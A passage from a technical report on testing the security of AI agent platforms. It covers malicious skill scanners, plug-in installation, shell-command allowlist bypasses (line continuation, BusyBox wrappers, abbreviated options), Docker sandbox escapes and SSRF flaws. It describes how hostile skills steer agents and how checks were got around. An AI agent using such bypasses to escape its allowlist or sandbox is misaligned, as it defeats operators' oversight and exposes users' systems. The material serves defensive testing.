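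Precision depends on how common bad skills are. If a share *p* of skills is bad, the recall is *r* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then the precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table shows the results for 10,000 skills at three values of *p*.

| Share of bad skills | Bad skills blocked | Bad skills let through | Sound skills blocked | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16% | 13 | 3 | 583 | 2% |
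| 11.9% | 982 | 208 | 514 | 66% |
| 26.1% | 2,154 | 456 | 432 | 83% |

The first row uses the rate in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. The second uses Koi's count from ClawHub, and the third uses SkillScan's figure for vulnerabilities. The first two rows assume that SkillScan detects malicious skills as well as it detects vulnerabilities, which the study did not measure.

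At the lowest rate, the gate would block about 45 skills for every malicious one it stopped. That is too many to block automatically, but a registry could have people review the 6% of skills that the scanner flags. At the highest rate, about 6% of the skills that got through would still be vulnerable.

The measured rates are also less certain than they look. Liu and colleagues give a margin of ±4.7 percentage points for precision, which matches a calculation based on all 200 skills. But precision depends only on the 60 flagged skills, which give a 95% interval of about 76% to 93%. The interval for the false alarm rate is about 3% to 11%, so the 583 in the first row could be anywhere from 300 to 1,100.

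Attackers can also run a public scanner on their own skill and change the skill until it passes. Unit 42 examined a skill with 22 MB of padding after its malicious instructions, enough to exceed the size limit of many scanners. ClawHub's checks passed it. A test of the gate should therefore submit an oversized file with a harmless canary instruction at the start. The scanner should report that it could not finish, and the gate should hold the skill for review.

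### ClawScan and the scanners of late 2026

OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) runs several scanners on a skill and gives their findings to a model, which inspects the skill and writes the final verdict. In July, the configuration matching ClawHub's own used NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a set of fixed rules, and GPT-5.5 as the judge. The documentation includes an example of why one scanner is not enough. A test skill from the security company Trail of Bits claims to summarise a spreadsheet but also prints all environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. Cisco's scanner rated it safe, while SkillSpector advised caution.

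*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows some of the results from November.

| Scanner | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
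| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The tool skill-vetter, which guides a coding agent through a review, performed best overall. Even so, if 16 of 10,000 skills were malicious (0.16%), it would stop 15 of them but also block 627 harmless skills. Many of the false alarms came from ordinary use of passwords and keys. For example, one scanner blocked a telephone skill for sending its key to the service that had issued it. When Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, missed a malicious skill, it had usually detected the threat and then dismissed it during its own review.

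A scanner's behavior depends on the model it uses. With GPT-5.4 in place of Qwen3.6, skill-vetter blocked 31% of harmless skills. A registry therefore needs a regression test for the scanner itself. Before ClawScan's maintainers accept a change to ClawHub's configuration, they run the new configuration on part of SkillTrustBench, a set of labelled skills, and save the results as a dated baseline.

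That benchmark may be too easy. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that AI-Infra-Guard, with the strongest models, achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) above 0.98 on SkillTrustBench. Yang and colleagues found that the same scanner scored at most 0.90 across seven datasets, and 0.16 with one model on a set of real malicious skills. That set also included harmless skills that were unusually difficult to classify, since earlier researchers had labelled all of them malicious.

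Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners' verdicts on ClawHub skills with human reviewers' verdicts. The scanners found between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, a broader category than malware. Neither study tested ClawScan's July combination of scanners and judge, which may do better than its individual parts.

Watching a skill run may reduce false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a system that also used evidence from running each skill caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner, but wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones, compared with 40 for Cisco's. The new system also used a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from running the skills.

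Scanners for MCP servers have done no better. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 purpose-built malicious servers, and one scanner, mcp-scan, detected only 4. Some malicious packages will get past any of these checks, so the platform also needs tests for what happens after one gets through.

### Installation

OpenClaw installs many plug-ins with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. An npm package can include scripts that run during installation. OpenClaw's *fix(plugins): ignore install scripts during plugin/hook install* turned these scripts off, and *fix(security): harden plugin/hook npm installs* extended the protection to an earlier step, when npm packs the files.

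According to an advisory on GitHub, npm still applied a settings file inside the package, which could make it start a program of the attacker's choice. The advisory classifies this as a vulnerability, even though OpenClaw treats installed plug-ins as trusted, because the program ran before anyone had enabled the plug-in. A test that planted only an install script would have passed despite this vulnerability, so the test should also record every program that npm starts and compare the list with the programs a normal installation needs.

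Plug-in archives are another risk. Suwansathit and colleagues mention a critical advisory about path traversal during plug-in installation. The test archive should contain one file whose name leads outside the plug-in's folder and one link that points outside it. If the platform refuses the archive, the tester restarts the gateway to check that it does not load a half-installed copy.

The same study found that OpenClaw checked neither a signature nor a hash (a fingerprint of the contents) when it installed a skill. By September, OpenClaw had documented that a failed integrity check stops a plug-in installation. To test this, the tester sets up a local registry that serves a plug-in and then an altered copy under the same version number. Unpinned versions need a separate test, in which the registry offers a newer version and the tester reinstalls from the saved configuration. The installed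 version must stay the same until the operator asks for an update.

OpenClaw asks for confirmation before installing from a new Git or npm source but treats ClawHub as trusted, which seems too lenient given the scanner results. The `--force` option skips the confirmation but should not override the operator's installation policy. The test sets a policy that forbids the plug-in, tries to install it with `--force`, and checks that OpenClaw refuses. As a control, the same command must succeed once the policy allows the plug-in.

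### Loading

A plug-in's code should not run until the operator enables it. PraisonAI's tool loaders broke a similar rule. The test plug-in writes a marker as soon as the platform loads its main file. Without enabling the plug-in, the tester restarts the gateway, lists the plug-ins and runs the diagnostic command, because any of these might load the file just to read the plug-in's description.

Tests of deny rules need to check both that the platform leaves the forbidden tool out of the list it sends to the model and that it refuses the call if a mock model makes it anyway. A platform could easily hide a tool from the model and still run it.

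Disabling a plug-in must work on a running gateway too. According to OpenClaw, only the owner can do this by chat command, and the agent gets a new list of tools on its next turn. The test calls the plug-in's tool again on that turn and checks any web address or timed job the plug-in had set up. Someone other than the owner then tries to re-enable the plug-in, and this attempt must fail.

### Running

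To test whether a plug-in stays within its declared access, the tester has to observe what it does. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,405 tools on 273 MCP servers. ToFu uses each tool's description to infer what its inputs should mean, sends inputs that break the limits this implies, and where possible records the file, process and network operations that follow. If a tool is described as reading only inside a workspace but opens a file elsewhere, that is a violation, even if the tool returns normally. A language model helps interpret the descriptions but does not judge the results.

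ToFu found 253 verified bugs, which affected 343 tools on 118 of the servers. Most of these bugs are probably due to carelessness. The method is weaker against deliberate attackers because they write the descriptions themselves, and a plug-in that declares access to everything can never exceed its declaration. The test is useful only if the operator must approve the declaration and the platform enforces it.

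### A hostile plug-in as a permanent fixture

All these tests can share one fixture, a harmless plug-in that tries each forbidden action and records which succeed. A companion skill covers attacks through the model. The fixture needs several builds because a platform that correctly rejects the bad archive never loads the code inside it.

| Attempt | Positive control | Under OpenClaw's policy | If users can't judge |
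| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An archive puts a file outside the plug-in's folder | A file inside the folder arrives | Failure | Failure |
| An altered file installs under an old version number | The original file installs | Failure | Failure |
| A pinned plug-in changes version on reinstallation | An explicit update changes it | Failure | Failure |
| npm starts the fixture's program during installation | The program runs when the tester starts it | Failure | Failure |
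| Code runs before the operator enables the plug-in | It runs afterwards | Failure | Failure |
| The model calls a tool that a deny rule covers | The call works without the rule | Failure | Failure |
| The plug-in reads an undeclared canary file | It reads a declared file | Expected | Failure |
| The plug-in starts an undeclared program | It starts a declared one | Expected | Failure |
| The plug-in sends a canary to an undeclared address | It reaches a declared address | Expected | Failure |
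| The skill gets the agent to run a command outside the allowlist | An allowed command runs | Failure | Failure |
| The skill gets the agent to ask the user to install a program | The agent passes on a harmless notice from the skill | Expected | Failure |

*AgentTrap* (2026), a set of runtime tests with hostile skills, has a useful record format. Each entry lists the trigger, the attacker's objective, the pass and fail conditions, and the signal that shows the attack worked.

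The plug-in should log each attempt before making it, and a separate program should record the effect. If the plug-in kept the only record, a sandbox that blocked its log would look the same as one that blocked the attack. With both records, the tester can tell whether an attempt succeeded, was blocked by the platform, or never took place. If it never took place, the result is inconclusive. Every marker needs a token unique to the run, as in Garware's PraisonAI tests.

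The suite compares the results with a saved file of expected results and reports any difference, including an action the platform has newly blocked. This matters most for the three rows about undeclared access. OpenClaw now prompts operators to accept the capabilities of most third-party plug-ins. If it also limits plug-ins to those capabilities while they run, the expected results in these rows should change to failures under its own policy.

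A mock model can make the forbidden command call with the allowlist switched on, but the test in the last row, which copies yahoofinance, needs a live model. In that test, the program should only write a marker, and the tester acts as the user.

The fixture must be harmless if it leaks. It should contain no real secrets, connect only to addresses on the test machine, and do nothing unless it finds a file that exists only in the test environment. It should also stay off public registries, where a user might install it or a scanner's developers might add a rule that recognises it by name. It is still worth running ClawScan on a private copy to see which of the forbidden actions the scanners would have caught before installation.

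## OpenClaw's command allowlist and sandbox

A hostile skill or web page can lead the model to request any shell command, and OpenClaw must then decide whether to run it. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, when the command check is on, the execution process first parses the command's text to find the programs it names, then checks the allowlist and any recorded approvals.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes for this check. `deny` blocks every command on the host, and `full` runs every command without asking. `allowlist` refuses commands that are not on the list. `ask` refers those commands to the operator, and `auto` sends them to an automatic reviewer first. The machine that runs the commands has its own policy file, and the stricter of the two policies applies. Tests are simplest in `allowlist` mode, where a command that is not on the list must not run. The tester should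 first print the effective policy with `openclaw approvals get`, since a stricter file on the host could block every attack regardless of the mode being tested.

A few text filters, such as `head` and `wc`, can run without an allowlist entry. OpenClaw treats them as safe commands because they may only transform text that another program passes to them and may not open files.

### Three bypasses fixed in three days

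Between 22 and 24 February 2026, OpenClaw's developers patched three ways around the allowlist.

One allowlist bypass used line continuation, where a backslash at the end of a line in a shell joins that line to the next. Inside double quotes, OpenClaw's checker treated the backslash and line break as an ordinary escaped character. It therefore treated a nested command split this way as plain text, but the shell joined the pieces and ran the command. GitLab's *GHSA-9868-vxmx-w862* (2026) lists 2026.2.22 as the fixed version. The checker now refuses any command containing this kind of line break.

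Another bypass involved BusyBox and Toybox, single programs that each contain many standard Unix tools, including a shell. If an operator chose "allow always" for a command that went through BusyBox's shell, OpenClaw saved BusyBox itself as trusted. Other commands could then run through the same shell without a prompt, as VulnCheck's *Exec Approval Bypass via Unrecognized Multiplexer Shell Wrappers* explains. OpenClaw already looked inside some wrappers (programs that launch other programs), such as `env` and `nohup`, but not BusyBox.

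The last involved abbreviated options. Many GNU tools accept a shortened option name if it matches only one option. OpenClaw could treat `sort` as a safe command but banned the option that makes it start an outside program. According to Sonatype, the ban covered only the option's full name, so an abbreviation passed the check. The code also permitted any option that was on neither its allowed list nor its banned list.

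Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three bugs, which developers handled separately, to the same assumption that a command's text is enough to determine what it will do. The checker interpreted the text by different rules from those used by the shell or program that then read it. OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026) gives the same cause for a fourth flaw, involving the `env` wrapper. Version 2026.2.23 fixed that flaw and added test cases that compare the checker's interpretation with what runs.

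### Earlier and later cases

The advisories' publication dates give a misleading order. The March advisory on safe commands, GitLab's *GHSA-3xfw-4pmr-4xc5* (2026), describes how a checker miscounted the arguments of `grep` and let a file name through. Version 2026.2.21 had already fixed this bug, a day before the first of the three bypasses above. GitLab's *GHSA-3x3x-h76w-hp98* (2026), published the same day, describes how attaching a value directly to a short option let a safe command write files.

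The earliest case by fixed version is GitLab's *GHSA-3hcm-ggvf-rch5* (2026), which concerns commands nested inside double quotes. Version 2026.2.2 blocked them. The line-continuation bypass used the same method with an added line break and was fixed 20 days later.

The April flaw involved environment variables, which can change what the same command does. OpenClaw blocked a list of dangerous variables, but according to GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026), the list lacked four that affect Mercurial, Make and Rust's build tools. Version 2026.4.8 added them. The advisory's title puts the flaw in the same "class" as one in an earlier advisory.

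The July advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026), describes a flaw in checking commands on a node (a paired machine). The checker approved a command as safe, but the shell then expanded one of its arguments into several words, and the command treated one of them as a file name. Version 2026.5.18 fixed this. In February, GitLab's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp* (2026) had described nearly the same flaw, with nodes among the affected configurations and a fix in version 2026.2.14. Neither advisory explains whether the February fix missed some nodes or a later change undid it. A test run on a real node from February onwards would have caught either problem.

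OpenClaw also had repeated problems with wrappers. OSV lists a fix in version 2026.2.22. In April, CraftedSignal's *OpenClaw Exec Allowlist Bypass Vulnerability (CVE-2026-41390)* (2026) described lasting trust in `script`, a program that records terminal sessions and can launch other commands, which version 2026.3.28 had already fixed. According to GitLab, OpenClaw could still check the inner command but run the wrapper around it until version 2026.5.26. OSV had given the same cause for the `env` flaw three months earlier, so the comparison cases added in February evidently did not cover every wrapper.

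Other variants use start-up files that a shell loads before running its command, as in Positive Technologies' *CVE-2026-41392*, or shell expansion inside blocks of multi-line input, which Rapid7 lists as fixed in version 2026.4.22. OpenClaw's macOS app has its own checker, written in Swift, which failed to recognise several shell options combined into one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53861* (2026) lists this as fixed in version 2026.5.6. A release numbered six days later fixed the same error in the code that rechecks commands, according to Vulners' *Shell Option Parsing Bypass in Exec Revalidation*.

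The maintainers accepted these flaws as valid. By 30 April, OpenClaw had closed 746 of 1,309 reports as invalid, so its advisories do not simply repeat what researchers submitted. The wider problem also continued after the spring. An audit by Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, all since fixed. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), mismatches between what OpenClaw checked and what it then did were a recurring theme.

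### Comparing the checker with a real shell

A test for any one reported command would have kept passing through most of this history. Covering the whole class requires testing an invariant that doesn't depend on a particular trick: if the checker allows a command, only the programs it identified may run, and only with the arguments it approved.

Running a command is the simplest way to find out what it does. The tester installs OpenClaw in a disposable container with no outside network access and an ordinary user account, turns on `allowlist` mode, and has a mock model request the command. A system tracer, such as `strace` on Linux, records every program that starts, its arguments, and the files it opens. The test compares this record with the checker's list of programs and arguments.

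There are three results to check:

- If the checker allowed the command, the record must not contain a program or argument missing from its list.
- If the checker refused the command, nothing from it may start.
- If the command is one of the permitted controls, it must run and produce the right output.

The controls should be commands that operators actually use, including some with quotation marks and several steps.

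Some commands have effects without starting a new program. A shell runs built-in commands itself, so the forbidden command should be a separate program that writes a marker. To detect file reads by safe commands, the test also needs a canary file in the working folder, and it fails if one of them opens that file. On Alpine Linux, most standard tools are links to BusyBox, so the tracer has to record both the name the shell called and the file it links to.

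OpenClaw should run the command through its normal execution code, because a tester's own shell might interpret it differently. The program behind `/bin/sh` differs between Debian, Alpine and macOS, so testers should run the same commands through the gateway, a Linux node and the macOS app. As with PraisonAI's loaders, a pass on one path doesn't show that the others are safe. The Swift checker shows why a shared set of commands is useful, because a command that one checker misreads is an obvious one to try on the other.

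### Changing the text but not the meaning

The comparison can reveal a misreading only when run on a command that triggers it. A generator can produce many such commands by rewriting a forbidden command in ways that don't change its effect. The table groups the rewrites by the flaws they would probably have exposed.

| Rewrite | Versions that fixed such flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Break a line where the shell will rejoin it | 2026.2.22 |
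| Nest the command inside the text of a permitted one | 2026.2.2, 2026.4.22 |
| Start the command through another program | 2026.2.22, 2026.2.23, 2026.3.28, 2026.5.26 |
| Abbreviate an option, or combine several | 2026.2.23, 2026.5.6, 2026.5.12 |
| Use an argument that the shell expands | 2026.2.14, 2026.5.18 |
| Move the instruction to an environment variable or start-up file | 2026.3.31, 2026.4.8 |

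Each variant runs twice. With the check off, the forbidden program must leave its marker, which shows that the rewrite preserved the command's meaning. If the marker is missing, the variant is broken and the result is inconclusive. With the check on, the program must not leave a marker.

The generator should also combine rewrites. Line continuation became dangerous when combined with a nested command, even though OpenClaw had blocked plain nested commands three weeks earlier. Ten rewrites give 10 single variants and 90 ordered pairs, or 100 variants of each command, few enough to run automatically. Any variant that gets through becomes a permanent test case.

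The main weakness is that people choose the rewrites, so a generator with no rule for BusyBox would have missed it, just as OpenClaw did. To find more wrappers, the tester can run every program installed in the container with the marker program's path as an argument and see which ones start it. This finds simple wrappers but not those that need a particular option before the path.

The tests also need inputs that target flaws in how OpenClaw matches allowlist entries. Before version 2026.3.11, OpenClaw ignored case when it compared paths, and a wildcard meant for one character could match the slash between folders, according to GitLab's *GHSA-f8r2-vg7x-gh8m* (2026). NixOS lists another flaw in pattern matching, fixed in version 2026.5.18. OSV describes a flaw on macOS nodes where entries matched only a program's name, so a local file with the same name could run. For each entry, the test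 should try a program with the same name in another folder, one whose path differs only in case, and one a folder deeper than the pattern allows.

Operators can also restrict a program to certain arguments. Corgea reports that OpenClaw did not enforce these restrictions until version 2026.5.12, even though the tool's description included them. Commands did not have to be rewritten to bypass them. A test that permitted one script and tried to run another would have exposed the flaw. This test works only if the allowlist has no unrestricted entry for the same program, because OpenClaw falls back on such an entry by design.

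### Refusing what the checker cannot read

The checker should not let a command run automatically if it can't determine what the command will do. In the `sort` flaw, the checker broke this rule by letting unknown options through. OpenClaw now rejects unknown long options and ambiguous abbreviations for safe commands. It also rejects nested commands and redirections in `allowlist` mode, and does not permanently trust a wrapper that it can't safely unwrap.

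A test sends malformed and unfamiliar input, such as unclosed quotes, made-up options and random sequences of shell symbols. The test fails if any program starts, even if the command ends with an error, because the shell may have run part of it first. Each input needs a control that differs as little as possible, such as the same command with the quote closed. The tester should also make the parser throw an error, to check that the surrounding code does not allow the command when the parser returns no result.

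The same test works for environment variables. The tester sets a variable with an invented name and checks whether it reaches the command. If it does, OpenClaw is passing on any variable it does not recognise, and a dangerous variable in a future build tool will get through too. For commands that run through a shell wrapper, OpenClaw documents a short list of variables that a request may set, mostly for language and terminal colours. The tester can use one of these as a control, since it should reach the command.

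Refusing every unknown variable would break builds that depend on custom variables. An operator who needs those variables can allow them by name, or run the build in a container, where a harmful variable can do less damage.

### What an approval covers

An approval lets an operator allow a command that is not on the allowlist, so the operator has to see the command that will run. Before version 2026.3.11, a node could show the operator a harmless inner command while running a different program that wrapped it, according to OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp* (2026). OpenClaw now ties each approval to the exact program and arguments and shows the inner command only as a preview.

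To test this, a program acting as the operator's app captures the approval request and compares it with the tracer's record of what ran after approval. The two must match argument by argument, because two different commands can look the same when their arguments are joined with spaces.

OpenClaw also stores a plan containing the approved command, its working folder and its session. If a caller changes any of these afterwards, the gateway rejects the run. The following tests check this behavior.

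| Tester's action | Forbidden effect | Positive control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes one argument, the folder, the agent or the session after approval | The changed command runs | The unchanged command runs |
| Edits the approved script before it starts | The edited script runs | The original script runs |
| Repeats a command after a one-time approval | It runs without a new prompt | It ran the first time |
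| Approves a request after it expires | The command runs | An approval in time works |
| Chooses "allow always" for one command inside a wrapper, then sends another | The other command runs without a prompt | The approved one runs again without a prompt |
| Sets an environment variable differently on the gateway and the node | The command runs with a value outside the approval | It runs when the values match |

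The last row covers a mismatch that NixOS lists as fixed in version 2026.6.5. The control for the wrapper test should use a wrapper that OpenClaw recognises, such as `env`, because OpenClaw may correctly decline to save trust for other wrappers. Pending requests expire after 30 minutes by default, so the test needs a shorter limit or a simulated clock.

When a command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to one file and refuses the run if it can't identify exactly one. But an approved script may load other files while it runs, and according to its documentation, OpenClaw does not track every way a program can do this. A test that edits one of those other files should record the result as a known limit. A stolen gateway token could once be used to rewrite the approval policy itself, so an attacker who had one would not have needed to exploit the script checks.

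### Docker settings

OpenClaw can run the agent's commands in a Docker container, which has its own view of files, programs and the network. Until February 2026, it passed the container's settings to Docker without checking them. An attacker could therefore use a malicious plug-in or an altered configuration file to change those settings and remove the container's isolation.

The most dangerous setting gave the container access to Docker's control socket, which local programs use to send commands to Docker. An agent with access to that socket can start another container that can read the host's files. Other settings could put the container on the host's own network or turn off seccomp and AppArmor, two Linux features that restrict what a program can do.

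The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6. A new 208-line validator rejects mounts (host folders made visible in the container) that expose the socket, certain system folders, or any parent folder containing them. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that the earlier isolation had come entirely from Docker's defaults, and that nothing in OpenClaw stopped a configuration from switching them off.

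Like the command checker, the validator reads text that another program then acts on, in this case a path passed to Docker. A symbolic link inside a permitted folder may lead to a forbidden one. A check that adds a slash to a folder's name before comparing paths can also miss the root folder, whose name is already a slash. Tests of the validator alone could repeat such a mistake, so it is better to check which folders are accessible from inside the container.

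The tester tries each dangerous setting through every route that can supply it: the configuration file, a plug-in and the agent. OpenClaw may refuse to start the container. If the container starts, a small probe program inside it checks three things.

| Area | Settings to try | What the probe must not find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mounts | A forbidden folder, its parent, the root folder, and a link to each | Docker's socket, or a canary file from outside the workspace |
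| Network | The host's network | A test server that accepts connections only from the host itself |
| Privileges | Each security profile turned off | A missing seccomp filter or AppArmor profile, or any power absent from a saved list |

For the positive control, the tester starts a container by hand with each dangerous setting, and the probe must detect that setting. The tester should do this on a throwaway virtual machine, because the control removes the isolation. A second control writes a file in the workspace through OpenClaw's normal container. The suite should run on Linux, since Docker on a Mac uses a virtual machine and "host network" may refer to that machine's network. Some Linux systems lack AppArmor, and its test is inconclusive there.

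The validator's list of forbidden folders, as given in the paper, omits home folders, presumably because people keep projects there. But OpenClaw stores its command approvals file in the home folder by default. The test should therefore put a canary next to that file and fail if the container can read or change the canary.

The tester also has to test the container from outside. Suwansathit and colleagues cite an advisory about a remote desktop that let anyone on the network into the sandbox without a login. A scan from another machine would have found the exposed desktop.

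Finally, the tester should confirm that commands run in the container. With the host setting on `auto`, OpenClaw uses the sandbox when one is available and otherwise runs commands on the gateway's machine. The tester stops Docker, requests a harmless command that leaves a marker, and checks the host for that marker. If the operator has explicitly required the sandbox, the marker must not appear.

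### Whether isolation can replace the allowlist

Holloran (2026) argues in *Sandboxing Coding Agents* that approval prompts and allowlists cannot contain a coding agent, but that limits on file and network access can, provided the operator also keeps secrets out of the agent's reach. The history of OpenClaw's checker supports the first claim. Its developers spent months fixing one case after another in which it misread commands, and each new shell feature or program could add another.

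Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted programs directly, without a shell, as a partial fix. This would remove the line-continuation flaw, which depends on a shell joining the lines. The other two February flaws would remain, because BusyBox selects which tool to run from its own arguments and `sort` expands abbreviated options itself.

Isolation can protect the user's keys even when the platform parses a command incorrectly. If the keys aren't in the container, no command run there can expose them, including commands that nobody has anticipated. Isolation is also easier to test, since a tester can list a container's mounts but not every way to write a command. But the Docker flaws show that isolation can fail, and it often isn't switched on. The sandbox for untrusted code in OpenClaw 2.0 is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning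 security dumpster fire* (2026).

Isolation doesn't prevent bad actions within its limits. An agent that is allowed to push code to a company's repository can push the wrong code even from a perfect container. Somebody has to judge that action, and they need a readable and accurate command to do so. Some tasks also have to run on the host.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines permission rules with a sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces on shell commands and every process they start. Commands still go through the usual permission rules unless the user chooses a mode that can run them automatically. The sandbox does not cover Claude's file tools or MCP servers, so those need separate tests.

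For OpenClaw, this suggests prioritizing the container tests, then the approval tests. The allowlist is still useful for reducing approval prompts, and OpenClaw describes command approvals as a way to reduce accidents, not as a barrier between users. But a team that relies on the allowlist to stop an attacker assumes that the allowlist's checker parses every command as the shell does.

To make commands easier to read, OpenClaw can optionally highlight parts of them in the approval prompt, using a parser to identify those parts. This can bring back the old problem, because if the parser misreads a command, the highlighting may draw the operator's attention to the wrong program. Tests should therefore also run the variants that once got past the checker through the approval prompt, and check that the highlighted programs are the ones that run.

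## Pydantic AI: server-side request forgery

Agent platforms fetch web pages, images and attachments from their own process, which a sandbox for shell commands does not restrict. Strangers often supply the addresses, and an address that points into the server's internal network can cause server-side request forgery (SSRF).

An ordinary web application can often avoid fetching unknown addresses, but an agent's work requires it. The addresses come from users, web pages, the model's tool calls and model providers. AI SDK is a library for building AI applications. Its *Secure URL Fetching* explains that many providers return a link to a generated image or video. The library downloads the file on the server, so a compromised provider could choose the address the server fetches.

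Agents also often run on cloud machines, where a metadata service at a fixed internal address gives programs temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. The service can't distinguish requests the agent makes for itself from requests it makes for a stranger.

### Unchecked addresses in the message history

Pydantic AI is a Python framework for building agents. Several of its chat interfaces accept the message history from the user's browser, which can include attachments given as URLs. Before version 1.56.0, a helper function downloaded these attachments without checking where the URLs led. According to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026), an attacker could use this to reach internal services or steal cloud credentials. The flaw, CVE-2026-25580, has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026) is dated 6 February, and a CISA note from three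 days later in MITRE's *CVE-2026-25580* records no exploitation.

Whether the helper ran depended on the model provider and the type of file. For example, the OpenAI integration downloaded audio and documents but not images, and the Amazon Bedrock integration downloaded everything except audio. Across the six integrations listed in the advisory and the four file types, at most 12 of the 24 combinations led to a download. A test that attached an image through the OpenAI integration would have detected no request to an internal address, even on a vulnerable version. A positive control with the same image on a permitted outside server would have exposed this flaw in the test, because that server would have received no request either.

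Glama, a directory of MCP servers, hosts a copy of the code that fixed the flaw. The code allows only HTTP and HTTPS, looks up the host name once, and checks every address returned. If they all pass, it connects to the first one instead of looking up the name again. It follows up to ten redirects itself and repeats the checks each time. Developers who need internal addresses can set the `allow-local` option, which turns off the check for private addresses. The maintainers promised that cloud metadata addresses would stay blocked even then.

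### Two incomplete fixes and a sibling path

An IPv6 address can embed an IPv4 address in several formats. The check for private addresses extracted the IPv4 address from the most common format before comparing it with the blocked ranges. The check for metadata addresses compared them as plain text, so a metadata address embedded in IPv6 did not match its list. With `allow-local` on, no other check remained to block it.

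OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026) describes this as an incomplete fix, tracked as CVE-2026-46678, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-46678* (2026) dates the advisory to 21 May. Version 1.99.0 added unwrapping for three forms, but the fix was still incomplete. The maintainers' next advisory, CVE-2026-48782, covers further forms and lists 1.102.0 as the fixed version, according to Corgea's *pydantic-ai*. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026) dates this advisory to 26 June. The maintainers note that a standard cloud machine does not route these further forms, so few installations were exposed.

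The maintainers' tests on Glama missed the first of these flaws because they include wrapped addresses for the private check but none for the metadata check. Version 1.102.0 decodes six wrapped forms, and the original fix blocked two IPv4 metadata addresses. Testing each address in all six forms, with `allow-local` on and off, takes only 24 cases.

The original list of private ranges has no entry for NAT64, an address form that some networks translate back to IPv4. On those networks, the default setting also appears to have let through internal addresses wrapped in this form, although both advisories limit the flaw to applications that use `allow-local`.

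A related flaw involved the same message history. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3693* (2026) reports that from version 1.65.0, a user could include a reference to an uploaded file, such as a cloud storage address. Pydantic AI passed the reference to the model provider unchecked, and the provider fetched the file with the application's credentials. An attacker who knew or guessed a file's identifier could therefore read someone else's file. Version 1.106.0 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-54249, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54249* (2026) classifies as SSRF.

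The provider made the request, so a test server on the internal network would not have detected this flaw. The test needs a stand-in for the provider that records every file reference it receives. A user's message names a canary file that the application never shared, and the test fails if the stand-in receives that reference. As a control, the developer's own code attaches the same file, and the stand-in must receive the reference.

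### Weak and missing guards in OpenClaw

OpenClaw has a shared guard that is supposed to block internal addresses. Suwansathit and colleagues count seven bypasses of it in the February snapshot, all involving forms or ranges of addresses that the guard did not recognise. Three of the fixes from that month, and a later one, show the pattern:

- **2026.2.14:** wrapped IPv4 addresses written out in full, according to OSV's *GHSA-jrvc-8ff5-2f9f* (2026).
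- **2026.2.19:** ISATAP, another way to put IPv4 inside IPv6, according to OSV's *GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77* (2026).
- **2026.2.22:** several IPv4 ranges reserved for special uses, according to OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026).
- **2026.3.28:** four special-use IPv6 ranges, according to OSV's *GHSA-g86v-f9qv-rh6m* (2026).

ISATAP is also one of the forms that Pydantic AI did not decode until version 1.102.0. Pydantic AI's maintainers could have found the gap earlier by using OpenClaw's test cases.

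OSV's *GHSA-x22m-j5qq-j49m* (2026) describes a different problem in the extension for Feishu, a workplace chat service. Two paths, one that sent media to a chat and one that processed images in documents, fetched remote addresses without calling the guard. An attacker who influenced the agent's tool calls could make OpenClaw fetch an internal page and upload the response to Feishu. Version 2026.2.14 made both paths use the shared guard.

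The image tool had also bypassed the guard, according to OSV's *GHSA-56f2-hvwg-5743* (2026), and GitLab lists the same problem in attachments and the extension for Tlon, another chat service. Some downloads in the Microsoft Teams adapter still bypassed the guard until version 2026.2.26, according to OSV's *GHSA-7qf6-h84j-8fq4* (2026).

The suite needs to test both the guard itself and whether every feature uses it. Testing the guard against a table of difficult addresses would not have exposed the Feishu flaw, because even a perfect guard would not have protected Feishu. A test that only sends one ordinary internal address through every feature would pass even if the guard missed ISATAP addresses.

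### Testing the guard

| Case | The guard must refuse | The guard must allow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private | The first and last address of each private range | The nearest public addresses |
| Loopback | The machine's own IPv4 and IPv6 addresses | A public address of each kind |
| Link-local | Both ends of the range, and each cloud's metadata address | The nearest public addresses |
| Special-use | An address from every other range that is not public | The nearest public addresses |
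| IPv4 inside IPv6 | Each internal address above, in every wrapped form | A public address in the same form |
| Other spellings | The same internal addresses written in full or as one number | A public address spelled the same way |
| Name | A name that resolves to an internal address, and one that resolves to both a public and an internal address | A name with only public addresses |
| Redirect | A public page that redirects to an internal address | A public page that redirects to another public page |
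| Protocol | An address that refers to a local file | An ordinary HTTPS address |

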